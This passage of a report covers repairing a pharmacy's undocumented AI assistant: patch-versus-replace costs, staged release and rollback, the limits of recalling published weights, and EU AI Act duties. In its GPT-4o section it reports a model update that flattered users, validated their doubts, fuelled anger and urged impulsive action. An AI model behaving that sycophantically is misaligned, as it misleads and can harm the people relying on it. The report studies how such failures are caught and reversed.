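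Complete data doesn't always come with a good description. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited 41 model releases and classed 14 as open-source or reproducible. All 14 provided training code and data that others could obtain again, but none reported the mix of languages in enough detail, and only three reported the mix of subjects. The pharmacy would have to search the data to find out how much of it concerns children's medicines.

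It should also download its own copies of the fine-tuning data, code and checkpoints in case the originals go offline. These are much smaller than the pretraining text.

### When replacement costs less than patching

Suppose replacement costs R, a patch to the old model costs P_old and a patch to the new one costs P_new, with staff time and testing included. Replacement pays for itself after n patches, where

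n = R / (P_old − P_new)

If moving to a documented model takes 400 hours of staff time, and each patch takes 100 hours on the old model but 60 on the new one, the pharmacy breaks even after ten patches, or two and a half years at four patches a year. These hours are invented, and there seems to be no published comparison of the real costs.

Patches to the old model may also take more work over time, because each one has to preserve the earlier repairs and the list of tests grows. If the tenth patch takes 200 hours instead of 100, replacing the model makes up for the initial work sooner. The new model will need some patches too, and if it has more faults than the old one, replacement could end up saving no work.

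Patching is likely to be cheaper when a model has one fault and otherwise works well. Replacement makes more sense when faults keep appearing in unrelated subjects or when each patch breaks an earlier one. The pharmacy should then usually start from an existing documented model, because pretraining its own would add at least $160,000 in computing costs on top of the work of writing answers about doses.

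## Releasing a repair, undoing it, and the law

Customers will probably find problems that the tests missed, whether the pharmacy patches its old model or moves to a new one. The engineers can limit the harm by releasing the change gradually and keeping a way to undo it. There seems to be no study of how best to release repairs to models without training records, so the procedure here follows ordinary software practice.

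### Starting with a small share of customers

The engineers already have a copy of the old model in storage that nobody can overwrite. They should also compute a hash of each file, which is a short string that an algorithm such as SHA-256 calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a matching hash will show, even years later, that a file is the one they tested. The tokeniser, adapters, system prompt and filters need hashes too, because a change to any of them can alter what customers see.

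Next, the engineers run the repaired model beside the old one. The repaired model receives a copy of every live request, but customers see only the current system's replies. If the wrapper still sends dose questions to a pharmacist, the engineers can use the pharmacist's replies as the correct answers for comparison. At 50,000 dose questions a year, about 137 arrive each day, so the repaired model would answer 299 in just over two days. If all 299 answers are safe, a fault rate of 1% is unlikely.

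A side-by-side run can't show how customers respond to the new replies. To learn that, the pharmacy has to release the repair to some of them, perhaps 5%, and keep each customer on one version for a whole conversation. The small share limits the damage but makes rare harms hard to detect, since it would include only about seven dose questions a day and take more than six weeks to reach 299. Common faults appear sooner. With a million requests a year, a repair that broke 3% of answers would cause about four new mistakes a day among these customers.

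The engineers should decide in advance what will make them stop, such as one unsafe dose or a doubling of complaints about refunds. If none of the conditions they chose occurs, they can increase the share in steps.

Undoing a safety repair restores the faulty model. If the pharmacy removed its patch and went back to the exact old system, the adult doses might return too. It should therefore keep the dose wrapper in place throughout the release, and if it has to undo the patch, it should run the old model behind the wrapper.

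### How to undo each kind of repair

| Repair | How to undo it | What can prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Restore the earlier code and instructions | Nobody saved the earlier system prompt |
| Adapter or learned prefix | Detach the file | A later patch depends on it |
| Edited or merged weights | Load the saved checkpoint | Nobody kept the checkpoint |
| Replacement model | Send requests back to the old model | Filters and monitors now fit only the new model |

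Loading a saved checkpoint restores the old model exactly. If the pharmacy merges an adapter into the weights and later loses the old checkpoint, it can subtract the adapter, but rounding makes the result inexact. Suppose the file format keeps three significant digits. A weight of 0.000123 plus a change of 0.005 gives 0.005123, which the file stores as 0.00512. Subtracting 0.005 then gives 0.00012 instead of 0.000123. Such errors may well be harmless, but the engineers would have to test the result as a new model.

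It is also safest to remove patches in reverse order, newest first. If the engineers trained a second adapter with the first one attached, the second may not work without the first.

### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company had to reverse. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

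OpenAI had tested the update more thoroughly than most operators could. It ran automated evaluations, had experienced staff talk to the model and gave it to a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, a decision it now says was wrong.

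User ratings were a poor check on this fault because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they can favour agreeable answers. The pharmacy could have the same problem, since a worried parent may prefer a confidently stated dose to a referral. A rise in customer satisfaction therefore wouldn't show that the repair was safe.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version. The full rollback took around 24 hours because the engineers had to keep the service stable, and the prompt change gave some protection in the meantime.

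Unlike the pharmacy, OpenAI had full records of the update. It knew it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it suspects weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. But its explanation on 2 May was still an "early assessment". OpenAI could roll back the update without waiting for an explanation because it needed only the earlier version and a way to redirect traffic, and an operator without any training records can have both.

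### Why patches need testing together

OpenAI had tested many of its adjustments separately before combining them. Each main change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One patch can also undo another. For example, training Llama-2-7B to show less gender bias brought back some of its toxic answers.

If the pharmacy has five repairs that it can switch on or off, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. It needs to test only six: the combination it plans to release, and the five versions with one repair missing, so that it knows what will happen if it has to withdraw one in a hurry.

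Testing the combination can reveal a fault only if one of the tests covers it. OpenAI evaluated its combined model, but none of its tests measured sycophancy. The pharmacy should therefore keep a test for every fault it has repaired, including those that haven't reappeared for years.

### How undocumented patches add to the original loss

At the start, the engineers could subtract the base model's weights from the contractor's and see exactly what the contractor had changed. Suppose that they then make three patches and save only the final model. The same subtraction now gives

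θ_now − θ_base = Δ_contractor + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃

A later engineer can calculate the total but can't separate it into its four parts. If the model starts refusing refunds, the engineer won't know whether the contractor or one of the patches caused it. Somebody may also delete an odd-looking rule from the system prompt without knowing that it compensates for a side effect of the second patch. A checkpoint saved after each patch would let the engineer calculate all four parts.

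For each patch, the pharmacy should keep the kinds of records it lacks for the contractor's model, including the training examples and who wrote them, the code and settings, hashes of the model before and after the patch, and the model's replies to every test. A short note should explain why the team made the patch and what it tried without success, since nobody can work that out from the weights. The record needs little space. Four thousand examples of 250 tokens come to roughly 4 megabytes of text, and a typical adapter takes up tens of megabytes.

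Someone outside the repair team should try to reproduce the patch from its record. A second training run may not give identical weights, but it will reveal a missing file or setting while the people who made the patch can still supply it.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

The pharmacy can withdraw a repair because its model runs only on its own servers. A developer that has published its model's weights has much less control. One example is the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway created with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

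The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a huge index of online images and their captions. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched that dataset for child sexual abuse material by comparing images with hashes of known abuse images, including perceptual hashes, which can still match after small changes to a picture. Thiel also used classifiers and looked for images similar to those already found. The search found many hundreds of known instances, as well as new ones that outside organisations then verified. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned* (2024) puts the total at more than 3,000 suspected instances, about a third of them externally validated.

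LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline immediately. Eight months later it released a version with more than 2,000 of the suspect links removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. This didn't change any model already trained on the old version. ABC News reported that Thiel praised the clean-up but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

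Runway removed its stable-diffusion-v1-5 model from Hugging Face in August 2024, days after a researcher had asked the company why it was still available. Runway called this a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. But in May 2025, *Deepfakes on Demand* listed stable-diffusion-v1-5 as one of the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face, so somebody had evidently put a copy back on the site. The two models together had 5 million downloads a month, and the paper gives no separate figure for version 1.5.

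Nobody can withdraw copies of a model that people have already saved, and developers of open-weight models can't make sure that users install a corrected version. Removing a model from a hosting site still deters many casual users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

The pharmacy is one of those users. If the developer of its base model finds a fault, the pharmacy may never hear about it unless an engineer checks the developer's announcements. The developer might also take down the model and the page that describes it, so the engineers should save both now. If they later have to download a copy from somebody else, they can check that it is the same file by comparing its hash with one from the original release.

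### EU law and missing training data

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider is broadly anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They delayed the rules for high-risk systems but didn't change the deadline for older general-purpose models or the Commission's power to order recalls. These are the main dates for repairs:

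| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of newly marketed general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for providers that don't comply |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models marketed before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications |
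| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Paragraph 111 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) makes an allowance for missing data. It says that providers of models marketed before 2 August 2025 don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn anything "where some of the information about the training data is not available", where retraining or unlearning is impossible for past actions, or where recovering the information would be disproportionately burdensome. The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its summary of the training content.

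This concession covers only retraining and unlearning, so providers must still meet their other duties by August 2027. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They also don't apply to other EU laws, including those on liability, so the pharmacy couldn't rely on paragraph 111 if a parent sued it over a dose. Paragraph 111 is more likely to help the base model's developer than the pharmacy, which probably isn't the provider of a general-purpose model.

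The Act doesn't ensure that the records a future operator needs will be kept. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to document training and testing for the authorities, or prepare documentation for firms that build on the model, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary, but a future operator can't use a summary of the training content in place of the data.

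### When a repair makes the operator a provider

Someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the European Commission compares the training compute C of the modification with that of the original model:

C_modification > C_original / 3

If an operator without records can't reasonably be expected to know C_original and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. For most models this is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². For models with systemic risk it is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

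Training the pharmacy's patch on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the lower threshold. To cross it, the engineers would have to train their 7-billion-weight model on about 800 billion tokens. The base model may not count as general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a general-purpose model would normally have used more than 10²³ operations, and a model of this size trained on 2 trillion tokens would have used only 8.4 × 10²².

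UNDO makes unlearning more durable by partly damaging a model and retraining it. Its strongest version used 60–80% of the compute of retraining from scratch. An operator who did this to someone else's general-purpose model would probably use enough compute to become its provider, unlike one who used a quick method that only hid the knowledge.

The new provider's duties would be limited to the modification. It would have to document what it changed and summarise the data it used, but it wouldn't have to reconstruct the original developer's records. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one would count as having it too. The new provider would then also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks.

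### Orders to fix or recall a model

The Commission can request information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can also require providers to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is unclear what a recall could achieve once people have copied a model's weights. The AI Act's definition of a recall, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of an AI system or an end to its use. The definition applies to systems, not models, but an order about published weights could hardly require more than an attempt to withdraw them. Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would count as such an attempt, and copies remained available afterwards.

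Under the December 2026 ban on abusive image generators, a provider's duties also depend on how it released its system. The ban covers systems intended to make such images, and systems that can foreseeably and repeatably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. If users get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective action, but only as far as is reasonable given the release method. The European Parliament and Council give open-source release as an example. The safeguards they list include refusal training, instructions and output filters, none of which needs the original training data.

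### Changes to AI in medical devices

Medical devices already on the market may fall under new rules when their makers repair them. The AI Act treats an AI safety component as high-risk if the device it belongs to needs approval from an outside assessor. The requirements for such systems start on 2 August 2028. Under the 2026 amendments, a system marketed or put into service before then has to meet them only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

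The closest term the Act defines is "substantial modification", a change that the maker didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Correcting a wrong number on a warning screen might not count as one, but retraining a system that recommends doses could well count.

The rule could discourage good repairs. A maker that has lost its training records might struggle to document an old system for a full assessment, so it might choose a minor patch over a better fix that would require one. The definition also lets makers prepare by describing likely repairs, and the tests for each, when they first have a device assessed.

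The pharmacy's assistant probably isn't a medical device while its purpose is to handle orders and refunds. It could become one if the pharmacy started offering it as a tool for working out children's doses, so the engineers should get legal advice before they release a patch that lets the model answer questions about those doses itself.
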